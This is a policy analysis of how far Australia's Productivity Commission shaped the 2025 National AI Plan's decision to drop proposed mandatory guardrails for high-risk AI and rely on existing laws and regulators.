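# The Productivity Commission's influence on Australia's 2025 National AI Plan

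## The Commission and the 2024 proposal for mandatory guardrails

The National AI Plan (the Plan) is the Australian Government's policy statement on artificial intelligence. Tim Ayres, the Minister for Industry and Innovation and Minister for Science, released it on 2 December 2025 with Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy. It covers data centres, skills, public services and safety. Its central choice on safety was to keep established laws as "the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks" (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *National AI Plan*, 2025). The government decided not to go ahead with the mandatory guardrails it had proposed fifteen months earlier, which were ten legal duties for developers and deployers of high-risk AI. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall called this a "major reversal" in *Australia's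 national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (2025).

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission (the Commission), the government's independent economic adviser, had recommended nearly the same course. In the interim version of *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), it asked ministers to pause the guardrails, check existing laws for gaps, and treat AI-specific regulation as a last resort. The Plan's central choice matches this advice, but the match alone does not show that the advice produced the decision, because ministers could have reached it for other reasons. Possible reasons included a new industry minister, complaints from business, and an approach based on existing law that the government had itself outlined in 2024.

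### The Commission and its inquiry

The Commission researches and advises on economic, social and environmental questions. The Productivity Commission Act 1998 underpins its independence, and the Commission works in public. For an inquiry like this one, it invites submissions, publishes an interim report with draft recommendations, takes comments, and then sends a final report to the Treasurer.

Treasurer Jim Chalmers requested five inquiries at once, one for each "pillar" of the government's productivity agenda, and the Commission received his terms of reference on 13 December 2024. He asked for interim reports in the middle of 2025 and final reports within twelve months, and for the benefits to be measured where possible. The inquiry into data and digital technology went to Commissioners Stephen King and Julie Abramson.

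Chalmers, the Treasurer, did not ask the Commission to judge the guardrails, which were the industry minister's proposal. His terms of reference for the productivity inquiry do not mention AI. The Commission itself chose to examine AI regulation, and the final version of its *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) gives the reasons: countries disagreed about how to regulate AI, industry wanted certainty, other inquiries already covered matters such as skills, and the government had put forward proposals of its own.

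The Commission's productivity brief also shaped that judgement. Published studies put AI's effect on multifactor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital combined) at between 0.5% and 13% over a decade. The Commission thought a gain above 2.3% was likely, worth roughly $116 billion in extra GDP over the ten years, but stressed how uncertain this was. This estimate of AI's benefits explains why the Commission worried about rules that might slow adoption, but it does not measure what the guardrails would have cost.

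Ministers were free to ignore the Commission's advice. The Commission can recommend changes, but it cannot make, amend or suspend a rule. Ministers decide on policy, and economy-wide legal duties of the kind proposed in 2024 would have needed legislation.

### What the government proposed in 2024

The industry department proposed the guardrails under Ayres's predecessor, Ed Husic. In January 2024, after a first round of consultation, the government concluded that voluntary commitments from companies would not prevent harm in high-risk settings. It appointed a temporary AI Expert Group to advise on binding ones. According to the ADM+S Centre's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024), the group included Kimberlee Weatherall, who later co-wrote the article that described a reversal.

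Husic released the result, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), on 5 September 2024. Its premise was that the current regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. The department argued that many existing laws bind the businesses that use an AI model and miss the companies that build it. Those laws also tend to act after harm has occurred, and their force stops at the edge of each regulator's territory. The guardrails were meant to work earlier, before a system reached the public. An organisation that developed or deployed high-risk AI would have to:

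1. publish an accountability process, with clear roles and a strategy for complying with the law;
2. run a risk management process across the system's life;
3. secure the system and govern its data, including where the data came from;
4. test the model before release and monitor it afterwards;
5. make sure that people can understand the system, oversee it and intervene;
6. tell people when AI informs a decision about them or when they are dealing with AI, and make its best effort to keep AI-generated content detectable;
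7. give people whom the system harms a way to challenge its use or results;
8. share information about data, models and risks with other firms in the supply chain;
9. keep records that allow outsiders to check compliance;
10. carry out a conformity assessment, which certifies compliance with the other duties, before the system goes on the market, and repeat it periodically.

The department did not settle whether the developer, a third party or a regulator would do the assessment required by the tenth duty, and how strict the duty would have been depended on that choice. Enforcement and liability were also unsettled because they depended on which legal route the government took.

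The department preferred to define "high risk" by principles rather than by a fixed list of uses. An organisation would weigh the risk of harm to a person's rights, physical or mental health or safety, and legal position, as well as to groups and to the economy, society, environment and rule of law. It would then consider how severe and widespread those harms might be. Software that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would count as high risk, because it can discriminate and exclude people from work. Software that fills in payroll forms from existing timesheets probably would not. The department also asked for views on a list like those the European Union had enacted and Canada had drafted.

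General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, did not fit this scheme because nobody can foresee all their uses. The department was not quite consistent about which of them to cover. It confined the extra category to "advanced, highly-capable" models in one passage, but proposed applying the guardrails to every general-purpose model in another. It then asked respondents whether the guardrails should apply to all these models, and whether a threshold for the computing power used in training would be a better marker. The proposal would have required developers to test these models for dangerous capabilities, and to disclose to the government any training run for a large state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities.

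The department proposed three legal options for imposing the same ten guardrails. Option 1, the "domain specific" approach, was to adapt existing regulatory frameworks one at a time. Under the "framework" approach, Parliament would put the definitions and guardrails into one statute, but they would not be binding until Parliament amended other laws to refer to them. Existing regulators would then enforce them. Under the "whole of economy" approach, Parliament would pass an AI Act enforced by an independent AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers. The Act would not apply where sector laws, such as those on medical devices, already served the same purpose.

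Reliance on existing law was already among the government's options eleven months before the Commission's interim report. But under Option 1, agencies would have reviewed their laws in order to write the guardrails into them, whereas the Commission wanted agencies to find out first whether existing law left a harm uncovered. It would have accepted an AI-specific duty only where nothing else could close the gap. The department also had reservations about Option 1. It said the approach would be familiar and cause little disruption, but warned that it was likely to be slow, to "exacerbate gaps and inconsistencies", and to fail to reach developers over whom regulators had no power. It thought elements of the other two options might still be needed.

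Consultation closed on 4 October 2024. *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis 2024) reports that the department had published 275 submissions by 17 October. *From proposed mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan* (Dogan Kosterit 2026) puts the total above 300 and reports that industry respondents emphasised the danger to productivity and innovation. Ministers were therefore hearing that argument from industry as well as from the Commission.

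### The order of events

The main dates run as follows.

- 1 February 2024: the Commission released three research papers under the title *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024). The headline of Startup Daily's *The Productivity Commission wants a light touch on AI regulation* (2024) gives the gist.
- 21 May 2024: in a submission to a Senate committee, the Productivity Commission's *Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the Commission argued that regulation should enable the adoption of AI and not stifle it.
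- 5 September 2024: Husic released the proposals paper on mandatory guardrails.
- 13 December 2024: the Commission received Chalmers's terms of reference.
- 3 May 2025: the Labor government won re-election. Ayres replaced Husic ten days later.
- 5 August 2025: the Commission published its interim report, with comments due by 15 September.
- 19 to 21 August 2025: Chalmers hosted the Economic Reform Roundtable, a meeting of ministers, business leaders, unions and others about productivity.
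- November 2025: Ayres announced an AI Safety Institute, a body to test AI models and advise ministers and regulators, as the Nagaland Tribune's *Australian govt releases national AI plan* (2025) recorded.
- 2 December 2025: Ayres and Charlton released the Plan. The government would pass no standalone AI law, according to MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025).
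- 10 December 2025: the Commission sent its final report to Chalmers. It became public on 19 December.

The final report is dated eight days after the Plan's release, too late to have shaped it, and in it the Commission discusses and welcomes the Plan. If anything, the Plan influenced the final report. The interim report had contained three draft recommendations on AI, the third of which was to pause the guardrails. By December there was nothing left to pause, so the Commission dropped that recommendation and mentioned the guardrails only as an example of what the government had "previously" proposed. The published advice that could have influenced the Plan is the interim report, released seventeen weeks before it, and the papers of early 2024.

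According to Government Career's *PC issues AI warning*, the Commission's earlier papers already described many AI harms as "old wine in new bottles" and favoured existing legal frameworks over new AI-specific law. Husic proposed the guardrails anyway, seven months after that advice became public.

### Four tests of influence

Four questions help to show whether the Commission influenced a decision or only agreed with it. They are worth asking about each decision separately, because the Commission may have influenced one and not another.

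The Commission's final report cannot have caused the decision because it came afterwards. The Commission's earlier case for relying on existing law did come before the Plan, but so did Option 1 and the objections from industry, so the order of events proves little about the Commission's influence. Publication dates are also an imperfect guide, because ministers may settle a question well before they announce the answer.

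The case for the Commission's influence is stronger if the decision matches its advice in detail. Many people preferred to rely on existing law, so agreement on that broad position is weaker evidence. A match on something more particular, such as a pause that lasts until agencies have finished their reviews, would be harder to attribute to coincidence. None of the Commission's three draft recommendations on AI asked for an AI Safety Institute, so the case for its influence over that decision starts out weaker.

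An acknowledgement from ministers would show that they knew of the Commission's advice, but not that it influenced them, since governments like to cite independent bodies in support of what they already want to do. In the 2024 proposals paper, for example, Husic's Department of Industry, Science and Resources presented its risk-based approach to mandatory guardrails as consistent with findings from the Commission's 2023 productivity inquiry. The Commission later asked the government to pause the mandatory guardrails. A lack of acknowledgement is also ambiguous, because ministers can take advice without saying where they got it.

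The Commission's influence depends on whether ministers would probably have made the same decision without its advice, and no document can settle that outright. The closest comparison is 2024, when the Commission gave similar advice and the government did the opposite, which suggests that the advice was not sufficient by itself. The comparison is rough because several things had changed at once by August 2025. The Commission now named the guardrails and asked for a pause, it was reporting to a Treasurer who had requested the inquiry, and a different minister was in charge of the policy.

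## The decision to drop mandatory guardrails

In August 2025, draft recommendation 1.3 of the Productivity Commission's interim report called for a pause on steps to mandate guardrails for high-risk AI until agencies had finished reviewing existing law for gaps. It would have let ministers apply the guardrails only to harms "that cannot be mitigated by existing regulatory frameworks", and only where "new technology-neutral regulation is not possible". Technology-neutral regulation targets a harm, whatever tool causes it.

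The Commission wanted the reviews done urgently but set no deadline. Elsewhere in the same chapter, it went further than its recommendation and said the government should also act on the reviews before returning to the guardrails. A pause on those terms could have lasted for years. The Commission objected to making the guardrails mandatory but not to offering them as advice. It thought the voluntary version, which the industry department had published in 2024, was useful to small firms with no risk procedures of their own.

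### The Commission's three objections

In its August interim report, the Productivity Commission gave two reasons against making the guardrails mandatory: they overlooked existing law, and they could class every large general-purpose model as high risk. The Commission also argued for outcomes-based rules in that report, but it did not raise the guardrails' focus on processes instead of outcomes as a separate objection until its final report, published after the Plan.

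The Commission argued that many high-risk uses of AI, such as sexual deepfakes, need no AI-specific rules because existing law covers them. In 2024 Parliament made it an offence to share sexual images of a person without consent, whether the images are real or fake and whatever software is used. The guardrails would have applied to high-risk uses even where such a law already covered them. The Commission's evidence of duplication came from the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medical devices. The agency had found close parallels to all ten guardrails in its own rules, so a company selling an AI diagnostic tool would have had to prove the same things twice.

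The medical device example is weaker than it looks. The department's proposed AI Act would have exempted fields, including medical devices, where sector laws were already adequate. Medical devices are also among the most closely regulated products, so little can be inferred from them about software that screens job applicants. But the Commission was right that nobody had mapped existing law across the economy before the department wrote its proposal. The department therefore proposed an exemption for duplicated duties without knowing how often it would apply.

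The objection about general-purpose models concerned a threshold that the department had never specified. Depending on where it was set, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok could all have counted as high risk, whatever their customers used them for. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, but the department had asked for views on this point, and a high threshold would have met the objection without pausing the guardrails. The Commission also said little about the department's reason for the category, which was that such models have unforeseeable uses. If each regulator reviews only particular uses, they may miss a danger in the model itself, such as its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The government returned to the most capable models in November 2026.

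The Commission's objection to mandating processes is the hardest to defend. It argued that risk management, testing and transparency do not directly prevent harm, and that they add cost where similar duties exist. Yet its example of existing law that works was the medical-device rules, which closely parallel all ten guardrails. If those rules protect patients, process duties can be worth having. The Commission also observed that larger companies already followed practices like the guardrails. Compulsion would therefore have changed little at those companies, but it would also have cost them little. What remains of the objection is mostly the concern about duplication.

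In its submission to the inquiry, ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, disputed the premise that existing law is enough on its own. It argued that existing law needs an overarching AI statute to function, because the complexity and opacity of AI systems and their supply chains make applying it "extremely difficult". If CV-scanning software rejects an applicant because of her ethnicity, for example, discrimination law covers the case, but she has to show what the software did, and the employer who bought it may not know. Duties to test the system, keep records and share information along the supply chain would produce the evidence she needs.

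The Commission conceded that a "black box" system might make causation harder to prove, and that responsibility could be unclear between developer, deployer and user, but it denied that the problem affects all laws. It said the guardrails would be unnecessary for some high-risk uses and insufficient for others, so gap analyses should first establish which laws are inadequate. The Human Technology Institute, another research body, had suggested a quick review of existing law alongside work on the guardrails. The Commission replied that the government would still be designing the guardrails without the review's results.

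This is a good answer to the claim that every law needs the guardrails, but a weaker one to the claim that many do. An agency can find a missing offence or an outdated definition by reading its statutes, but problems of proof are harder to find that way because they keep people from bringing cases. The choice between legislating first and reviewing first also affects who bears the risk. If the government legislates first, firms may pay for duties that turn out to be redundant, whereas if it reviews first, people whom AI harms in the meantime may have no practical remedy.

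### What the $116 billion measures

The Commission's economic case rests on its $116 billion estimate of AI's benefits. It calculated the gain in multifactor productivity by multiplying the share of economic activity that AI affects by the gain within that activity. The Commission started from a pessimistic estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu and changed two of its assumptions.

Both calculations assume that 20% of tasks are exposed to AI. Acemoglu assumed that using AI would be profitable for 23% of those, which gives 4.6% of activity. The Commission assumed 70%, because computing costs are falling and firms can buy ready-made products instead of building their own. That raises the share to 14%.

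Both also assume that AI saves 21.5% of the labour in an affected task. Acemoglu counted only the saving on labour, which is a little over half of the cost of production, and arrived at a productivity gain of 11.5%. The Commission assumed that in half of all uses AI saves capital as well: if eight programmers can do the work of ten, the firm also needs fewer laptops and less office space. Its figure was 16.4%. The two results are:

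- Acemoglu: 4.6% × 11.5% = 0.53%
- the Commission: 14% × 16.4% = 2.3%

The Commission converted the 2.3% multifactor productivity gain into a labour productivity gain of about 4.3% by dividing it by labour's share of income, 0.53. Applied to a GDP of $2.67 trillion, that gain is worth $116 billion, or $4,400 a person. A multifactor gain of 0.5%, at the low end of the published studies, would be worth about $26 billion. Because the Commission applied the percentage to one year's GDP, the $116 billion is best read as extra output per year once the whole gain has arrived, rather than a total over the decade.

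The estimated gain depends mostly on the assumption about adoption. Using Acemoglu's 23% for adoption and the Commission's figures for everything else gives a gain of about 0.75%, a third of the headline number.

This calculation does not account for regulation. The Commission based its adoption rate on the price of computing and the way firms buy software, and it said that it had not been able to estimate the effects of AI reforms directly. If the guardrails had cut profitable adoption from 70% of exposed tasks to a hypothetical 63%, the gain would have shrunk by a tenth, or about $12 billion. Whether the guardrails would have reduced adoption is debatable, because the Commission also wrote that consistent regulation can build trust in AI and make businesses more willing to adopt it.

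### The evidence from Europe

The Commission cited the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as evidence that regulation deters investment. Studies collected in the Commission's final report found that, relative to the United States, European firms cut data storage by 26% and venture investment in technology fell by 24%. The profits of data-intensive European firms fell by 1.9 percentage points. One study found that the law halved the number of new apps entering the global market. Firms with at least 5,000 employees spent more than US$3 million on average to comply, according to a survey of companies active in privacy, and the burden was proportionally heavier on small firms.

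The Commission acknowledged that most of the evidence is short-term and that the effects may have faded as firms adapted. It said changes in market concentration may explain some of the effects, but not the overall result. It also noted that many American firms had to comply as well, so comparisons with the United States may understate the damage.

A bigger difficulty is inferring the guardrails' effects from those of a privacy law. The GDPR covers personal data in almost every kind of business, whereas the guardrails would have covered high-risk AI and some general-purpose models. The figures also leave out any privacy gains for Europeans. They support the general claim that a demanding law can reduce investment, but they don't show how much the guardrails would have reduced it.

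The Australian evidence was thinner. The Australian Information Industry Association told the Commission that uncertainty about new laws had produced a "wait-and-see" effect. MYOB, an accounting software company, wanted to know the status and timetable of the guardrails. Montu, a health company, feared overreach but added that an absence of clear regulation "creates risks of its own". These complaints were about uncertainty, which the government could have addressed by either enacting the guardrails or dropping them. The Commission replied that new laws bring their own uncertainty until courts have tested them. In August it acknowledged it was hard to tell whether any of these concerns had reduced investment.

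### What ministers decided and how they explained it

The Plan never mentions the guardrails, so it gives no argument against them. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources described Australia's existing law in the Plan as strong and "largely technology-neutral", and left agencies and regulators to deal with harms in their own fields. It said the government would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary. It did not present this approach as a pause or tie any return to the guardrails to the completion of the reviews. The decision moved in the direction the Commission had advised but did not follow its advice fully, because the Commission had left the guardrails available for harms that nothing else could address.

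Ayres gave the fullest explanation on the day of the Plan's release, in *Ministerial Address to the Lowy Institute*. He expected "commentary" about the lack of a "singular AI Act" and gave three reasons for not having one. AI was advancing by the day, so a "set and forget" law might not keep people safe. Laws on privacy, intellectual property, workplace safety and consumer protection already applied to AI. A catch-all statute also "risks doubling up on rules" and weakening the regulators responsible for them.

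The concern about duplication restates the Commission's first objection. The argument about speed is more Ayres's own, and it is less convincing, because Parliament could have set duties in the Act and left the details to standards that a regulator updates. The speech did not mention the cost of the guardrails or the treatment of general-purpose models.

Charlton gave even broader reasons in the joint media release from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. He said the government's agenda would "attract positive investment", help businesses adopt AI and deal with "the real risks faced by everyday Australians". The release does not discuss the guardrails either.

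None of these documents credits the Commission with the decision. The Plan does not name the Commission in its text or references, although the references include the Tech Council of Australia, an industry group. Ayres cited the Commission once at the Lowy Institute, for a remark by its chair, Danielle Wood, that industry policy had come back into fashion. When he spoke of AI's promise for productivity, he cited the Reserve Bank in a footnote.

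Chalmers came closest to acknowledging the Commission's influence. Before the 2025 election, he said he had timed its inquiries "to inform whoever wins", as InvestorDaily's *Treasurer eyes AI and private sector to boost Australia's productivity* reported. When the interim report appeared, he described his aim as getting the most from AI while managing the risks, and called this "really consistent with the approach in the PC report", according to The Nightly's *AI is a ‘Game-Changer’*. Shepparton News quoted him on a "sensible, middle path". Two approaches can be consistent without one coming from the other, and few people would disagree with such a general aim.

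Chalmers' actions later that month are better evidence of the Commission's influence. InnovationAus' *News Wrap* reported that the government would review gaps in AI regulation before it considered a separate AI Act. The Commission, which reports to Chalmers, had recommended that order a few weeks earlier. But InnovationAus also wrote that the review appeared to continue two years of work under Husic, so the idea was not new to the government.

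### How people reacted

The national union body, the ACTU, objected before the government had made a decision. Its *PC Report proposes to sell out Australian workers and their industries* (2025), published the day after the interim report, accused the Commission of swallowing the arguments of multinational technology companies "hook, line and sinker". The ACTU wanted economy-wide regulation and a plan that put workers at the centre of AI adoption. The National AI Plan later promised unions a strong voice in how workplaces adopt AI, but it did not promise an AI Act.

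Hardly anyone opposed the gap analyses themselves, but submissions divided in much the same way over whether to finish them before introducing any mandatory rules. The Business Council of Australia, the Tech Council, Amazon, National Australia Bank and Wesfarmers were among those in favour. The ACTU, the United Workers Union, child-safety groups and the AI safety organisation Good Ancestors were among those who disagreed, many because they thought AI was moving too fast to wait. The Law Council of Australia was in a smaller group that supported the analyses but had reservations about the pause on mandatory rules.

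Labor was divided as well. InnovationAus described a "stoush" inside the party over a dedicated AI Act, which the promise of a review postponed.

When the Plan appeared, Australian Mining Review called it a "major backflip" in *Federal Government’s AI plan ‘abandons’ safety guardrails*. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall similarly saw a "major reversal". The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology professionals, welcomed the Plan but said in *Australia’s New National AI Plan* (2025) that the government should invest more in skills.

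### Other explanations for the decision

The ACTU's accusation suggests why the Commission's influence is hard to separate from that of business. The Commission quoted the industry association, MYOB, Montu and Westpac in support of its case, and many companies had made similar arguments to the department in 2024. If ministers found those arguments persuasive, they may have heard them from companies, the Commission or both. The Commission could add independence, since a Labor minister can more easily cite a public body than Amazon as a reason to hold back regulation, although Ayres cited neither for the decision to drop the guardrails.

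The change of minister probably mattered more than any single document. Unlike Husic, Ayres had not staked his policy on the guardrails. The project also seems to have been losing support inside the government. In 2025 Startup Daily reported that the department would not set up a planned AI advisory body, which was meant to build on the work of the expert group that advised on the guardrails. That group had already wound up. Ayres had spent 25 years as a union official and was no obvious opponent of regulation, so his arrival better explains why the government was free to drop the guardrails than why it wanted to.

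The Economic Reform Roundtable gave Chalmers an occasion to settle the government's position on AI, and the promise of a gap review came in the same month. The roundtable's influence is difficult to separate from the Commission's, however, because the Commission's interim report came out two weeks before the roundtable, and Wood spoke at the National Press Club in the week that InnovationAus reported the promise.

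Investment in data centres is a more plausible separate cause. The department discussed it throughout the Plan, counting announced projects that could grow to more than $100 billion and saying that the Plan should give global investors "confidence and certainty". Ministers who wanted that money had a reason to avoid a law that technology companies disliked. Yet Amazon announced its $20 billion investment in June 2025, nine months after Husic had proposed the guardrails and before anyone had withdrawn them. Investors may have expected the proposal to fail, or they may not have cared much about duties that fell mainly on particular uses of AI. Fear of losing data centres could still have influenced ministers, even if the risk was small.

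By 2025, a government that wanted to match its trading partners also had a less clear model to follow than it had a year earlier. Canada's AI bill, one of the models that Husic's department had considered, lapsed in early 2025, before the country's election, and in July the United States government published a plan to remove regulatory barriers to AI. South Korea, however, had passed a broad AI law in December 2024. The Commission calculated in December 2025 that jurisdictions with broad AI laws produced about 35% of the OECD's GDP, while those with no AI-specific law produced 49%.

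These changes help to explain why similar advice from the Commission failed to stop Husic, as does the timing. The Commission published its research papers in February 2024, just after the government had settled on binding rules and months before the government published the ten guardrails, so the Commission could not object to the guardrails in those papers. Husic could also easily accept the papers' main message without changing course. They said that AI could raise productivity if governments adopted "well-directed policy and regulation", and he could have described the guardrails in those terms.

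The proposal for mandatory guardrails had already stalled by August 2025, when the Commission was objecting to it specifically. MYOB's request for an update on the proposal reached the Commission before the interim report was published. The Commission therefore gave ministers a reasoned case for not reviving the guardrails, rather than halting a bill on its way to Parliament. By then, the minister who had proposed them was no longer in charge of the policy.

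## Reliance on existing laws and regulators

Without the guardrails, Australians depend on existing law to protect them from harm caused by AI. The Productivity Commission set out a procedure for checking whether that law is good enough, and for deciding what to do if it is not:

1. Find out how people use AI in a particular field, or soon will, and whether this makes a serious harm more likely than it would be without AI.
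2. Check whether an existing law covers the harm, and who could reduce the risk: the developer, the business that deploys the system or the person who uses it.
3. If the law covers the harm but fails in practice, improve the guidance or enforcement. If it does not cover the harm, amend it.
4. If amending the law is not enough, pass a new technology-neutral one, provided that it brings a net benefit and stays close to the rules in major economies.
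5. Regulate AI specifically only as a last resort, where nothing else would work.

The Commission called the check on existing law a gap analysis. In each field, it wanted the agency with existing expertise to do the analysis after consulting consumers, industry and outside experts. It expected these analyses to cover most areas of civil and criminal law.

The Commission had practical reasons for putting AI-specific regulation last. A general law against discrimination in hiring applies whatever tool an employer uses. If the law covered only discrimination by AI, employers could still discriminate using a spreadsheet, and they would be discouraged from using AI even where the alternative was no fairer. But the Commission accepted that technology-neutral law sometimes fails. Imported cars, for example, have to meet detailed design rules because the government judged that general law could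 not deal with dangerous defects. The industry department had made a similar case for the guardrails in 2024, when it argued for testing high-risk AI before it reached the public.

### Deepfakes and the meaning of "manufacturer"

The 2024 deepfake offence is the Commission's clearest example of technology-neutral law filling a gap. Fake sexual images were difficult and expensive to make until AI made them cheap, and they then spread online. Because the offence is sharing the images, the law needs no definition of AI and will still apply when the tools change.

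The offence is limited to people who share the images, and by December 2025 the government was considering further restrictions on the "nudify" apps that produce them. Such restrictions would target a tool, so under the Commission's procedure ministers would first have to show that technology-neutral law was inadequate. The offence is not evidence of the Commission's influence, since Parliament created it the year before the interim report.

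A different problem is that the Australian Consumer Law applies to manufacturers, but it is unclear who counts as the manufacturer of an AI product. Under the law, manufacturers are liable for safety defects and must reimburse shops for refunds when the manufacturer was at fault. The definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who "grows, extracts, produces, processes or assembles goods". Software counts as goods, but those verbs describe making physical products better than they describe developing AI. If one company trains a model, another retrains it on its own data and a third sells it inside a home assistant, it is hard to say which of them is the manufacturer.

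Business groups raised this uncertainty during Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025). Treasury replied that the same uncertainty arises with a caravan built from many firms' parts, and that nothing unique to AI prevented the definition from applying. It suggested an amendment to mention digital products expressly. It also said that one of the manufacturer's defences, that the defect did not exist when the goods were supplied, might need adjusting. That defence makes less sense for software that the manufacturer still controls after the sale. The uncertainty matters less to buyers, because they can claim a refund from the seller without working out who built the product.

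The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) found similar problems in medical-device law. Its *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that people in the software industry and clinicians did not recognise the legal meaning of "manufacturer". It was also unclear who counts as a device's "sponsor", the party responsible for its supply in Australia, when an overseas company offers software through an Australian platform. The TGA called for another review without deciding whether to amend these definitions or explain them in guidance. The Commission later overstated both agencies' positions by writing that they had recommended amendments.

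Some of the problems the TGA found needed enforcement more than new legal wording. Doctors increasingly use "digital scribes" to summarise consultations, and the developers claim these are not medical devices. Users told the TGA that the scribes frequently propose diagnoses or treatments that the doctor never mentioned. Software that does this meets the definition of a medical device and needs approval before sale, so some companies may already be breaking the law.

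ADM+S had argued to the Commission that AI's opacity makes existing law hard to use, and Treasury's review accepted that consumers might face "substantial difficulties" in obtaining evidence about how an AI product worked. Someone who wants a refund only has to show that the product failed, but someone who sues for damages has to show that the failure caused the loss. A proposed European directive would have had courts presume that link in some circumstances. Treasury found insufficient evidence that Australia needed such a rule, but said that examining the burden of proof in detail was beyond the scope of its review.

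### The Plan and the Commission's advice compared

The government answers the Commission's recommendations 1.1 and 1.2 in the Plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, which includes Action 7, "Mitigate harms". The table uses the wording of the Commission's final report, although the interim report had already called for gap analyses and the last-resort rule.

| Issue | The Commission's advice | The Plan's safety chapter |
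|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Existing law | Existing law as "the foundation" |
| Responsibility | The agency or regulator that knows the field | Agencies and regulators, each in its own field |
| Gap analyses | Finish, publish and act on current ones as soon as possible; begin any missing ones immediately | A list of current reviews, with no deadline for finishing them |
| New laws | Technology-neutral where possible | "Targeted laws where needed" |
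| AI-specific law | Only as a last resort | No such limit; the government "will not hesitate to intervene" |

The Plan matches the Commission's advice most closely on the broadest points. The government had least need of advice on these, because agencies already held the responsibilities that the Plan said they would "retain". Ministers did not adopt the Commission's more distinctive requests, which were for urgency, though like the Plan it set no date, and for a test that any AI-specific law would have to pass. The Commission's influence on the decision is therefore harder to establish than the general resemblance suggests.

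The missing test would have bound the government in future. The Plan allows more regulation if it is "needed to address bad actors or broader harms", and ministers could judge that need without first showing that existing or technology-neutral law had failed. In its final report, the Commission wrote that an explicit last-resort commitment "would add further clarity" for business. Ministers had an obvious reason not to make that commitment, since AI was changing quickly and they could not know what they would want to regulate next.

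### Reviews that began before the inquiry

The government was already paying for gap analyses before Chalmers ordered the productivity inquiry. The 2024–25 Budget provided $39.9 million over five years for AI policy and capability, including work to clarify and strengthen existing laws. The Budget listed health and aged care regulation, consumer law and copyright as priorities for immediate review.

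The TGA consulted the public from 12 September to 20 October 2024, according to its *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). It received 53 responses and published its findings on 25 July 2025 (Gordon, Wolbers and colleagues, *TGA publishes consultation findings*, 2025), eleven days before the Commission's interim report. Treasury opened its consultation on consumer law in October 2024 and finished its review a year later, between the interim report and the Plan.

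The Commission cannot have prompted either review. It recommended the TGA's review as a template for other agencies, and asked for future reviews to be more precise about which harm each proposed change would address and who should make the change. Its contribution was to turn a handful of reviews into a general method, and to argue that the government should finish them before considering an economy-wide law.

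### Whether the reviews had to come first

The Commission and the Human Technology Institute, at the University of Technology Sydney, disagreed mainly about that order. In *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025) agreed on the institute's behalf that technology-neutral law should be the default and that a gap analysis would help. But they thought a comprehensive analysis would be "Herculean" and unnecessary. They proposed a quick review of the areas of greatest risk while the industry department continued its work on the guardrails.

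Their version of the guardrails resembled the "framework" option of 2024, with default definitions and rules that other laws could depart from. Developers and deployers would have to take reasonable steps to reduce risks. The law would also presume that whoever was responsible for a decision made with AI was liable for its effects, unless they could show otherwise. That presumption could have helped with the problem of proof that Treasury left open.

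Davis and colleagues also argued that waiting causes harm, and they criticised the Commission for estimating AI's benefits but not its harms. Australians lost more than $2 billion to scams in 2024, and reported losses rose by over 25% in early 2025. From these figures they estimated that AI adds around $500 million a year to scam losses. The estimate is rough because it attributes the whole increase to AI. Technology-neutral law may be enough to deal with scams, because the government's Scams Prevention Framework puts duties on banks, telecommunications companies and certain digital platforms, whatever tools the scammers use.

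Later events have given more support to their other argument about delay. They warned that if the government waited, a crisis would determine when it acted, as had happened with cybersecurity and online safety, and that laws written in haste tend to be poor. In November 2026 the government proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent had accessed a Medicare data portal, as reported in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. The incident did drive the timing, but this does not show that the resulting law will be poor.

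The Commission replied that gap analyses were "a prerequisite" for AI-specific regulation, because without their results the department could not explain how the guardrails fitted with other laws.

The TGA's work in 2024 counts against this reply. Its consultation overlapped with the one on the guardrails, it held joint webinars with the industry department, and it compared its own rules with the proposed duties. The Commission later used that comparison as its main evidence of duplication. Agencies could therefore review their laws and help to shape the guardrails at the same time, so long as Parliament did not pass a bill before the reviews were finished. The Commission had a stronger case against enacting the 2024 proposal as it stood than against a framework law that allowed exceptions. Even a framework law, however, might have left businesses unsure which of its default rules applied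 to them until Parliament had settled the exceptions.

### What the government had finished by late 2026

The Commission's final report listed gap analyses completed by the TGA, Treasury and the health department. The Plan, published days earlier, had described the health department's review as still under way. The Reserve Bank and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority were monitoring AI but had not announced public reviews.

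Changes to the law came more slowly than the reviews.

- **Consumer law.** In Treasury's *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), the government promised to consult the states on "a handful of minor changes" and to make them "when appropriate". In April 2026 it introduced a bill against unfair trading practices, which would cover AI products along with all others. It was consulting on changes to competition law and consumer protection as late as November 2026, according to the Singapore newspaper Tamil Murasu (2026).
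- **Medical devices.** By July 2026 the TGA had published guidance on how the current rules apply to AI and made software a priority for enforcement in 2026 and 2027. The legislation still did not define AI software, as Clayton Utz's *Healthcare software* pointed out.
- **Privacy.** On 31 August 2026 Attorney-General Michelle Rowland released draft legislation that would give people a right to have personal information erased and subject companies' handling of it to a "fair and reasonable" test (Attorney-General’s portfolio's *Modernising Australia’s privacy laws for the digital age* (2026)).
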